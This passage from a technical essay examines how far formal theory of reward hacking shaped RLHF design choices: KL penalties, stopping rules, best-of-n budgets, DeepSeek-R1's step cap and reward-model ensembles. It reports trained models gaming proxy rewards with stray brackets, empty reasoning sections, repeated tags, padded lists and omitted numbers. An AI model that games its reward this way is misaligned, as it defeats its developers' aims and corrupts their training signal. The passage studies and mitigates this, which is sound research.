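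The team does cite formal work on proxies in the next paragraph, where it explains why it used a rule instead of a reward model. It writes that reward models suffer from reward hacking, citing six sources that include the 2017 paper on corrupted reward channels by Everitt and colleagues, and Gao's experiments. The cited papers describe the problem, but none contains a theorem that leads to the chosen rule. Still, the theory is more closely tied to a design decision here than in most places it appears. The team cites it to support the change of reward, but removed the KL penalty separately, without citing any theory.

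Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) connected the two in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, posted four days later. Their algorithm, Dr. GRPO, also leaves out the penalty. Citing Jaques's 2019 paper and Stiennon's, they explain that in RLHF the penalty keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate. In their view, this concern disappears when the reward comes from a rule, which has no training data to stray from. They add that removing the penalty saves the memory and computation needed for the reference model, and may improve results. For a model with 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes per parameter, the frozen reference copy takes 14 gigabytes and must process every response.

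The first of these reasons is extremal Goodhart in plain language. Liu and colleagues cite no theorem for it and hardly needed one, because OpenAI's papers had already explained the penalty in these terms. The reason is therefore weak evidence that the formal theory influenced their decision. But savings and speed don't fully explain the decision either, since the reference model required just as many resources in ordinary RLHF, where most developers still used it.

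Later teams often simply followed earlier work in removing the KL penalty. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long responses, lists the removal among several features adopted from *DAPO*, without further discussion.

### Does a checkable answer make the penalty unnecessary?

Ackermann and colleagues in effect tested Liu's reason directly. They trained small models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and used either a rule or a second language model to judge which answers to reward. The second model was given the right answer but could still be fooled. The table gives the share of test problems solved.

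| Model and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 billion parameters, rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and barely changed the larger model's. With the judge, removing the penalty led the larger model to get high scores by adding stray brackets and invented formatting tags, and it lost its ability to solve the problems. The models are small, and the larger model's results apparently come from single runs. Even so, the pattern fits Liu's argument, and it suggests that the argument should not carry over to training that uses a language model as a judge.

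A rule is still a proxy, however. Skalse's theorem applies to hand-written rewards as well as learned ones, and a check on the final answer does not test whether the reasoning was sound. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a model that received part of its reward for laying out its reasoning in a set format. The model sometimes left the reasoning section empty, which satisfied the rule. When a reward for length was added, some responses earned it by repeating the formatting tags.

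*Catastrophic Goodhart* would have given the teams a better formal argument for dropping the penalty than any they used. *DAPO*'s basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so no response can have an enormous error, and the heavy-tailed loophole can't exist. This argument wouldn't have settled the question, because a bounded reward can still go wrong in ordinary ways. Neither *DAPO* nor Liu's explanation mentions the theorem, although it had been public for months.

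### What happened when teams tested the penalty

Several groups ran the comparison that *DAPO* left out. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different forms of the penalty and with none. The version without a penalty had the best benchmark results and the most stable training. Its responses also grew longer, which usually goes with better reasoning in this kind of training. Liu and colleagues cite this project to support their claim that removing the penalty may help.

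The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that a KL penalty with a coefficient β of only 0.001 pulled the policy back toward the reference model in the second stage of training, until the divergence was close to zero and the AIME score stopped improving. The theory of the best penalized policy can't explain this. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), which is e^1000 here, so a penalty this weak should have no noticeable effect on accuracy.

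The explanation probably lies in the training process rather than in its ideal endpoint. *DAPO* points out that when the sampled answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. The KL penalty still affects the update, so a penalty that is negligible beside a strong reward signal can dominate once that signal fades.

Other tests mostly favoured weaker penalties but did not establish that zero was best. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) kept the penalty and reported better results with a coefficient of 0.0001 than with 0.001. In *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025), lowering the coefficient from the default of 0.04 to 0.001 raised accuracy from 53.9% to 56.3% on classifying images and from 63.6% to 65.8% on answering questions about them. The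 stronger penalty also made training less stable, and for about 200 steps the model wrote long, often nonsensical responses.

The visual-spatial team, by contrast, found that training tended to collapse without a penalty and that a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it. They suggested that their type of problem might be unusual. Because the results depend so much on the task, a team has little choice but to try several values, and none of these comparisons used a theorem to choose which ones.

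### Keeping the penalty for stability

Teams that kept or restored the penalty usually gave stability as the reason. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a base model with a trillion parameters. Such a model is very unlikely to produce step-by-step reasoning, so the first stage of training has to amplify it aggressively. The developers added a KL penalty toward the frozen original to control this. By this account, the penalty steadies the optimization, which would be just as necessary with a perfect reward.

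*Scaling Up RL* (2025) is a partial exception. It argues, against teams that had removed the penalty, that keeping it preserves variety, stabilizes training and reduces overfitting to "spurious reward signals". Such overfitting is the old worry about bad proxies, now applied to verifiable rewards. The developers had noticed that the penalty could dominate late in training, as in the Skywork experiment, so they periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. This resets the divergence to zero and lets learning continue.

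In theory, these resets have the same effect on the ideal policy as weakening the penalty. By Korbak's formula, one round of training multiplies the reference model's probabilities by e^(r/β). If the result becomes the new reference, a second round multiplies by the same factor again, for a total of e^(2r/β). After i rounds, the ideal policy is the same as after a single round with a penalty of β/i.

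Ackermann and colleagues include this derivation but show that it is incomplete. On the Reddit summarization task, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62% to 78%, and no fixed value of β did as well. They attribute the difference to the long stretches of training between resets, during which the policy settles into flatter regions where the reward model is more accurate. Developers were already using resets for another purpose before this explanation existed.

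## Has a theorem ever set a stopping point or an optimization budget?

One theorem, published in 2023, gives a rule for when to stop training, but the limits that developers report using came from experiments or from the cost of computing. A limit is a number, such as 400 steps, 12 nats or 64 samples, so the influence of theory would be easy to recognize if a theorem had supplied it.

### A stopping rule from geometry

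Jacek Karwowski, Joar Skalse (first author on the hackability paper) and four colleagues derived the rule in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They treat every policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces, which may have thousands of dimensions. Its corners are policies that never choose at random.

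For one prompt with three possible responses, the polytope is only a triangle. Its corners are always giving A, always giving B and always giving C, and a policy that mixes them lies somewhere between. Suppose the rewards are these:

| Response | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

A policy's expected reward is the sum of each frequency times its matching reward, so it rises at a constant rate in one direction everywhere in the polytope. A reward function can therefore be drawn as an arrow in that direction, and the angle between two arrows measures how much the reward functions disagree. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies identically.

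To find the angle here, we subtract each reward's average from its three scores. The true reward becomes (0.5, 0, −0.5) and the proxy becomes about (0.27, 0.37, −0.63). These vectors have lengths 0.71 and 0.78, and the angle between them is about 35 degrees.

Training on the proxy starts from a policy that gives each response a third of the time, and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first the policy can follow the proxy's arrow exactly, and the true reward rises too, as it must whenever the angle is below 90 degrees. Once the probability of C reaches zero, the policy is at an edge of the triangle and can only move along it, toward B.

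| Point on the path | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start: a third each | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| At the edge: A 47%, B 53% | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| End: always B | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The true reward then loses everything it had gained. In this account, it falls because the boundary forces training to turn away from the proxy's direction. Each new face the policy hits turns it further, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimization continues.

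A developer who sees only the proxy can still detect the turn, because the proxy starts to rise more slowly for each unit of distance that the policy moves. Call the angle between the proxy's arrow and the current direction of travel α, and suppose the true reward lies within θ of the proxy. In the worst case the true reward is α + θ away from the direction of travel, and it falls if that sum is more than 90 degrees. A little trigonometry turns this into the stopping rule. Stop before the first step for which

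(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's arrow)

With θ at 35 degrees, the right-hand side is about 0.45. The proxy gains 0.78 per unit of distance on the way to the edge and only 0.07 along it, so the rule stops training at the edge, where the true reward is 0.74. Karwowski and colleagues proved that, provided the rate of gain keeps falling during training, no other stopping point on the path has a better worst case over all the true rewards within θ of the proxy. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round. Anyone who copied it would stop before taking a single step.)

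### What the guarantee costs

The rule has to guard against a drop in any possible true reward within θ. The paper explains that, at the stopping point, further optimization would almost always lower exactly one of these rewards and raise most of the others.

The triangle shows how much true reward stopping early can lose. If the true rewards of A and B are swapped, B becomes the best response and the proxy is closer to the true reward than before, at only 25 degrees. Moving along the edge to B would raise the true reward from 0.76 to 1, but the rule still stops training at the edge. It would let training continue to B only if the developer could guarantee that the proxy was within about 5 degrees of the true reward.

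Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule on small artificial tasks: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, walks beside a cliff, branching trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. They paired true rewards with proxies at a range of angles, which gave about 30,400 data points. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without the rule and in none with it.

But stopping early lost, on average, between 10% and 44% of the attainable reward, depending on the kind and size of the task. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, but the 19.3% figure partly explains it. In the other four-fifths of cases, the fully trained policy was also the best one on its path, so stopping early could only lower the reward. The losses were smaller when θ was small. The researchers recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall in reward matters more than performance.

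### What a language-model team would have to know

To apply the rule, a team needs the distance between successive policies, the length of the proxy reward vector, and an upper limit on θ. All three are hard to get for a chatbot.

The stopping rule is hard to apply to language models because of the computation involved. A language model's polytope of visit frequencies has a coordinate for every token that could follow every partial text. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating these frequencies by sampling, but warn that the estimates may be noisy and take a lot of computation.

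The angle θ is a deeper problem. The proposal is to estimate it from the amount of data behind the reward model, or from expert judgements of the true reward. But for a single prompt, θ gives every possible response the same weight, however unlikely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token replies, nearly all of them gibberish. θ therefore depends almost entirely on how the reward model scores gibberish, and people's ratings of ordinary answers are little help in estimating it. The correlation in Laidlaw's theorem on the χ² penalty is easier to estimate. It is the cosine of a similar angle, but it weights each response by how often the reference model produces it, so a team could estimate it from a rated sample.

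Most developers expect their reward model to do well on familiar text and badly on unfamiliar text. The true angle θ for such a model may be very large, in which case the rule would stop training almost immediately. If developers instead estimate θ from familiar text and underestimate it, the guarantee no longer holds, and Karwowski and colleagues accept that the result can then be as bad as with no rule.

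No published RLHF project appears to have used the rule. Its use would have been the clearest case of proxy theory setting a training choice, because the choice could have been traced to a formula in a dated paper. The most likely reason is that nobody could determine θ, although even with θ known, it would have been hard to persuade developers to use a method that forgoes up to 44% of the reward.

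### From n samples to nats

RLHF researchers use the formula for best-of-n sampling more often than any other mathematical result when they discuss optimization budgets. The formula takes only a few lines to derive.

Each response has a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher, so a response at u = 0.9 is at the 90th percentile. For a single draw, every rank is equally likely. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating this gives the density of the winning rank, n uⁿ⁻¹. Because the density for a single draw is 1 everywhere, n uⁿ⁻¹ is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the likelihood of a response at rank u.

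KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the responses that win:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u)

The average of ln u for the best of n draws is −1/n, and so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-n has a divergence of 3.2 nats for n = 64 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1/n of responses has a divergence of ln n, which is always slightly higher, by at most one nat.

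The derivation assumes that ranks vary continuously, so that each individual response has probability zero. OpenAI stated this condition in its 2022 post on Goodhart's law. Strictly speaking, every language model violates it, because any particular text has some chance of appearing. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is only an upper bound, although several papers had treated it as exact. If a model has just two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula's value keeps growing with n.

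They also worked out when the error is negligible. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 64 and a δ of one in a million, that is 0.008 nats. For n = 60,000, similar accuracy requires a δ of about one in a trillion. Long answers easily meet this condition, but one-word answers don't. In either case, a team that uses the formula to stay within a KL budget won't exceed it, because the formula never understates the divergence.

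The derivation includes neither the true reward nor any error in the proxy. The formula converts a number of samples into nats but does not determine how many nats are too many.

### Budgets found by measurement

The best-known optimization budget is OpenAI's 2022 figure for reinforcement learning, about 10 nats before the true reward starts to fall. The figure came from experience with particular reward models. The researchers hoped to get much further as their methods improved, and Gao's experiments later that year supported that hope by showing that larger reward models tolerated more optimization.

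The figure also applies only to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that a nat of divergence does not mean the same amount of optimization in reinforcement learning as in best-of-n sampling, so the figure doesn't make 60,000 a sensible n.

A few months earlier, OpenAI had already trained its web-browsing system, WebGPT, with explicit KL budgets (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). For the largest model, the researchers tried a couple of budgets and had people compare the results. They used those comparisons to help choose budgets for the two smaller models. Within a budget, they picked the stopping point by reward model score. They used human evaluations sparingly because these were noisy and expensive.

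Nakano and colleagues chose n differently. For a given amount of computing per answer, a developer can run a large model a few times or a small model many times. They measured this trade-off, using a separate reward model to score the answers, and chose three efficient combinations of model size and n. The table lists these alongside the points at which they stopped reinforcement learning.

| Model size (parameters) | n chosen | KL of best-of-n, by the formula (nats) | KL where reinforcement learning stopped (nats) |
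|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 760 million | 4 | 0.6 | 10.5 |
| 13 billion | 16 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| 175 billion | 64 | 3.2 | about 12 |

The stopping points do not follow model size in any obvious way, which is what one might expect of numbers found by trial. More divergence does not always mean more improvement, either. The starting model had already been carefully fine-tuned on human demonstrations. At 175 billion parameters, people preferred the best-of-64 answers to the starting model's answers 68% of the time. They preferred the answers of the version trained by reinforcement learning only 58% of the time, even though it had diverged almost four times as far.

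Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Best-of-64 can visit many more websites and judge afterwards which were useful. They had also trained the reward model mostly on answers from the starting model and from best-of-n, so it may have been harder for best-of-n to exploit. None of these reasons comes from a theorem, and they cite no theorem for their choice of budgets or n. Their strongest system was best-of-64, whose answers people preferred to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. They kept n at 64 because of the compute required, and the danger of overoptimization played no part in that choice.

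WebGPT's training also included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.02. The divergence grew slowly at first, and the result was not very sensitive to the coefficient until late in training, so early stopping could replace some of the tuning. The following year, Gao found that early stopping and a KL penalty have similar effects.

### Training up to a limit and no further

If experiments can locate the point where a reward stops being useful, a developer can build that point into the training objective. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) did this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, using a small dialogue model based on GPT-2 and two rewards. One reward measured how closely a reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. For the true reward, they used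 an average of other automatic measures of quality and variety because human ratings were too expensive.

They first trained on each reward alone, with no KL penalty, and watched the evaluation score rise and then fall. They call the reward value at which the score peaked the *proxy point*. The rewards are correlated, so raising one moves the other, and the best pair of values when training on both was not the pair of separate proxy points. They therefore fitted a surface to the evaluation scores from all the runs and took its highest point.

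They then trained the policy toward those values. In one version, the policy stays as close as possible to the original model while each reward has to equal its proxy point. An adjustable weight on each reward enforces this by rising when the reward is below its proxy point and falling when the reward is above it. The weight can turn negative, which pushes the reward back down. Simply adding two rewards together does not provide this control, so one may pass its useful range while the other still has room to improve.

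Moskovitz and colleagues report better evaluation scores than with ordinary training. To avoid many exploratory runs, they also developed a version that searches for the proxy points during a single run, periodically checking the evaluation score and adjusting the targets.

This method draws heavily on theory, specifically the theory of constrained optimization. Its adjustable weights are Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for maximizing one quantity while holding others at fixed values. Proofs of convergence exist for idealized problems, but not for neural networks. Goodhart's law is used to explain why a limit is necessary, but the limit itself comes from the curves. Similarly, the KL penalty took its form from control theory, but OpenAI set β by hand for its summaries.

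Their curves also show the risk of carrying a budget from one project to another. The evaluation score began to fall before the divergence reached 1.75, so if they measured divergence in nats over whole replies, as OpenAI did, a budget of 10 would have been far too large.

A limit can also apply to which texts the policy may produce, rather than how far it may move overall. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that KL penalties and reward caps don't account for where the reward model is reliable, so a suitable strength is hard to find and the policy may stay needlessly close to the original model. Its method estimates how likely each next token would be in the reward model's training data and gives the lowest possible value to any token that would never occur there, while other tokens keep their ordinary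 value.

To support drawing the line there, they measured how often the reward model agreed with a gold reward model. It agreed on 75.9% of comparisons when the responses used only supported tokens and on 58.1% when they did not, where guessing would get 50%. They also proved that training improves steadily until it reaches the best policy within the supported region. As with several of the KL penalty's replacements, the theorem comes from the people who built the method. It does not cover the errors that remain inside the region, where the reward model still disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of comparisons. And since a language model gives every token at least some probability, a working version needs a cut-off below which a token counts as unsupported.

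### DeepSeek's last 400 steps

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, gives one of the most explicit optimization budgets for a widely used model. The second of R1's two reinforcement learning stages lasted 1,700 steps. Rewards came from rules, such as whether a final answer was correct, until the final 400 steps, when the developers added general instructions and rewards from preference-trained reward models.

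The paper justifies the 400-step limit by reporting that more steps with the preference reward "may lead to reward hacking". An appendix shows a run in which the score from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while the trained model's results on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, got worse. The paper cites no theorem for the limit and gives no formula for it.

For reasoning problems, they went further and used no neural reward model. Their reasons were again that they had seen reward hacking with such models in large-scale training, and that retraining them would take a lot of compute and complicate the process.

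R1's training included a KL penalty, but it could hardly have done the same job as a cap on training steps. In the first stage, the coefficient was only 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. They kept most of these settings for the second stage. A penalty measured from a moving reference slows the policy down without limiting the total distance it moves, while a cap on steps at least limits how long the policy can train against the learned reward.

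The developers trained for longer, saw a benchmark score fall, and then shortened the exposure. Someone who had read Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell might have predicted the fall, but would have needed the same experiment to arrive at the figure of 400.

### Choosing n from a theorem

General accounts of reward hacking rarely give a number for when to stop optimizing. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose that hacking occurs because a reward compresses many human aims into one score, so very different responses receive the same score and a strong optimizer finds the bad ones. This explanation is plausible and covers behavior from padding answers to tampering with tests, but it includes no quantity from which a team could calculate a limit.

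Some results bear on the choice of n in best-of-n. The simplest holds even if the proxy has no flaw. When the best of n draws is compared with one additional draw, the highest of the n + 1 scores is equally likely to belong to any of them, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). That is 80% for n = 4, 98.5% for n = 64 and 99.9% for n = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues showed that ties can only lower this probability, and they conclude that values of n below 1,000 already give a very good balance between win rate and divergence. However, the proxy determines which draw wins, and a larger n might still lower the true reward.

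Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, bring in the true reward directly. Their method, HedgeTune, starts from the same ranks as the KL formula and asks how good responses of each rank really are. Suppose, for illustration, that the true reward at rank u is

u − 0.5 × u⁵⁰

The subtracted term is tiny for most responses, so the proxy ranks them correctly. Above about the 94th percentile the term takes over, and the very highest-scoring response is worth only 0.5. Averaging over the winning ranks gives

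expected true reward = n/(n + 1) − 0.5 × n/(n + 50)

| n | Expected true reward |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 11 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 |

The peak is at n = 11. HedgeTune finds such peaks numerically for any set of paired proxy and true scores by solving for the point where increasing n further would bring no gain.

It can also tune *soft best-of-n*, which draws n responses and then picks one at random, with a parameter λ setting how strongly the odds favour high scores. When λ is zero, every response has an equal chance, and at very high values the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. The best λ is reached when, among the responses being picked, the higher-ranked ones no longer tend to be truly better.

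Khalaf and colleagues justify the search with a theorem that, as selection gets stronger, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. They state it for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. If the true reward is 1 for responses between the 60th and 80th percentiles of proxy reward and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others, the expected true reward turns twice. It rises from 0.20 at n = 1 to 0.30 at n = 3, falls to 0.03 at n = 20 and climbs to 0.63 at n = 1,000. The conclusion holds if the true reward, plotted against proxy rank, rises to a single peak and then falls, as in the earlier example. That shape seems a reasonable guess for many reward models, but a careful team would check several values of n before trusting the first peak it found.

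The method needs far less information than Karwowski's stopping rule. A team has to collect true scores only once, for a sample of the reference model's responses, and can ignore gibberish that the model would not write. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these scores from a language model acting as judge, or from a reward model too expensive to run on every request. The quality of the top 0.1% of responses is hard to estimate because a team must score thousands of responses to find a handful that good. The estimate is also only as reliable as the judge.

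A first experiment used 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt, with rewards altered so that the proxy was right except among its highest scores, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. With this reversal in only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ raised the expected true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n, from around n = 50.

The second experiment was closer to practice. It used small proxy reward models to rank 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The proxies were trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. A larger reward model supplied the true scores. When the true reward rose and then fell, a suitable n or λ reached the peak and avoided the decline. When the proxy was at odds with the true reward from the start, it was best not to select at all.

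These experiments all used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and Khalaf and colleagues report no use of HedgeTune in a deployed system. They note that many developers have preference data but no true scores to calibrate against, and they recommend that those developers use an ordinary hyperparameter search, trying several settings and keeping the one that works best.

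## Why are several reward models combined?

An optimization budget limits how far a policy can exploit a reward model's errors, but leaves the errors in place. Developers use an ensemble of reward models in the hope of making the errors smaller. If the models make different mistakes, a response that one of them overrates should get ordinary scores from the rest. The idea came from statistics and other branches of machine learning, and researchers then tested it on language models.

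### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. The simplest is to take the mean of the scores. A more cautious rule, worst-case optimization, takes the lowest score. The remaining rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

combined score = mean − λ × variance

where the developer chooses λ. The made-up scores below use λ = 0.5. Model 3 has a quirk that makes it overrate the off-topic answer, and all three models overrate padding.

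| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Good | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Off-topic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.50 |
| Padded | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

The mean ranks the off-topic answer above the good one because one very high score raises its average. The other two rules rank it last. None of the three rules catches the padded answer, because the models give it similar scores.

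The variance penalty gets harsher as an error grows. Suppose five models would give a response the same score, except that one overrates it by e points. The mean rises by e/5 and the variance by 4e²/25, so with λ = 0.5 the combined score changes by

0.2e − 0.08e²

A policy can gain at most 0.125 from this error, at e = 1.25. Once e passes 2.5, exploiting the faulty model lowers the combined score. Under the plain mean, the gain has no limit.

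The minimum of several reward models' scores overrates a response only if every model does. Coste and colleagues expect this to help prevent overoptimization, but underrating a good response can also do harm. Suppose answer A has a true reward of 1 and answer B has 0.5. One model scores A at 0.3, and all other scores are correct. A policy that starts by giving each answer half the time and is trained on the minimum will learn to give only B. Its average minimum score then rises from 0.4 to 0.5, while its average true reward falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

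### The first tests on language models

Coste and colleagues used Gao's design, in which a large gold reward model replaces human labelers. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the proxies in the main experiments had 44 million. They trained five proxies on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determined the order of the examples and the starting values of the output layer. They also ran the experiments with a quarter of the labels wrong, because human labelers often disagree.

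In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500 (a KL divergence of 8.4 nats), the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average single reward model's with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the reward models' scores still led to overoptimization, but taking the minimum or penalizing variance did not.

Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning with PPO. Over 3,000 steps without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably reduced its final gold score. In these experiments, an ensemble still needed a KL penalty, but a much weaker one than a single model did.

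With noisy labels, the variance across the five models' scores grew about 2.5 times during training when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained with a variance penalty. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was finding responses that only some of the models overrated, which is the kind of error an ensemble can correct.

The number of reward models and the value of λ were chosen by experiment. Four models did clearly better than three, and five did about as well as four. Most reasonable values of λ worked.

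### Where the idea came from

Coste and colleagues say they were inspired by work in "wider machine learning" that combines several estimators. They cite *deep ensembles*, a 2017 method from Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. In this method, a developer trains the same kind of neural network several times from different random starting points and treats disagreement between the networks as a sign of uncertainty.

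Coste and colleagues cite papers on imitation learning and offline reinforcement learning for the variance penalty. Offline agents can't test doubtful estimates, so they have good reason to avoid actions on which their estimates disagree. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* describes pessimistic ensembles as common in offline reinforcement learning. In 2019, Jaques and colleagues used the lowest of several estimates of future reward for a chatbot, though a KL penalty worked better. Coste and colleagues cite two textbooks on mathematical optimization for taking the minimum. The central idea of *robust optimization* is to prefer the option with the best worst case.

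Averaging reward models predates all RLHF work on chatbots. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which popularized the modern form of RLHF and appeared five years before Skalse's hackability theorem.

The theorem appears in Coste's paper only in an appendix of additional related work, where a paragraph describes overoptimization as a form of reward hacking and mentions Skalse's definition and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Neither the definition nor the model supports the choice of an ensemble or of a rule for combining scores.

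David Krueger co-wrote both papers, so at least one member of the team knew the theorem well. The team still justified its method on other grounds. The theorem was of little use to them because it doesn't favour one imperfect proxy over another.

This doesn't rule out an earlier influence. Someone who has helped prove that nearly every proxy is hackable has an obvious reason to work on reducing the damage, and methods sections don't normally explain the choice of topic. The position in an appendix may also be partly due to a conference page limit. The citations are much better evidence of where the method came from than of why the team wanted one.

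### Several small models or one large one?

In an earlier discussion under leogao's forum post announcing the 2022 overoptimization paper, a reader asked whether ten reward models with 10 million parameters each would do better than one with 100 million. A commenter, apparently one of the paper's authors, guessed that the ten would do "a lot worse" if trained in the obvious way, because "ensembling doesn't seem to work very well". The commenter had run few such experiments and thought that something more sophisticated might work.

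Coste and colleagues trained their ensembles in more or less the obvious way, and the ensembles worked. This doesn't contradict the guess, because they compared five models with a single model the size of each one, whereas the forum question held the total number of parameters fixed. They argue that a larger reward model requires expensive pretraining, while an ensemble only requires fine-tuning several copies of an existing model. They also found that the cautious rules still helped with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, so a developer can combine larger models with ensembles.

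A theorem in *No Free Lunch from Random Feature Ensembles* (2025) supports the guess in a simpler setting, where models compute a fixed set of random features and learn only how to weight them. For a fixed total number of parameters, one well-tuned model of this kind predicts new data more accurately than several smaller well-tuned ones combined. The disadvantage of using several nearly disappears when the models are large relative to their training data. However, the theorem covers prediction on ordinary new examples, and optimization pushes a policy toward unusual ones.

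### When the models make the same mistake

Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving reported disappointing results with reward model ensembles in 2022. They suspected that the members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained language model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this suspicion at Google by pretraining five language models at each of three sizes, with different random seeds. They fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

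The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. At the largest size, they agreed with people's choices between Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time, and reinforcement learning increased the disagreement. Reward models that are similarly accurate on familiar text can still differ in how they judge the text that optimization produces.

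Ensembles worked best when each reward model came from a different pretraining run. For Reddit summaries chosen by best-of-n, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the starting model's in 90% of cases with such an ensemble, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 85.3% with a single reward model. Ensembles with separate pretraining are also the most expensive, because a developer has to pretrain several language models to build one.

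The best rule for combining scores differed from the one in Coste's experiments. In this study, taking the mean was usually best or close to it, and taking the minimum was generally worse. The cautious rules did slightly better only in some tests with smaller reward models. Coste's proxy reward models were smaller still, so the two studies' results may be compatible.

Taking the minimum also has a technical problem. Reward models learn only from differences between scores, so one model may score every answer to a prompt 10 points higher than another and be just as accurate. Its scores would then never affect the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues corrected for this by adding a term to the training objective that pushes the sum of each pair's scores toward zero.

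Even the best ensembles do not prevent some kinds of reward hacking. In the human preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the answers were lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members used alone. When models were trained for summary quality, their summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and led models to leave out numbers, presumably because a summary that states less has fewer chances to be wrong.

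The researchers argue that the models in an ensemble disagree mainly when the choice between responses is close. Far from the training data, they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. If longer summaries were slightly better in the data, every model may score very long ones much higher. The policy then moves toward outputs whose scores are wrong even though the models agree on them.

This is extremal Goodhart, though Eisenstein and colleagues don't use the term. They analyse the problem as *underspecification*, an existing machine learning concept in which many models fit the training data but behave differently elsewhere. They cite Skalse's paper as earlier work on "reward gaming" and as a source for the name.

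### Averaging the models themselves

Running an ensemble takes more compute than running a single reward model, since every member has to score every response. It also takes more memory. Five reward models with 7 billion parameters each need about 70 gigabytes, compared with 14 for one. Ramé and colleagues avoid this with a *weight averaged reward model* (WARM). They fine-tune several copies of a pretrained model with slightly different settings, then average each parameter, or weight, across the copies to produce a single model.

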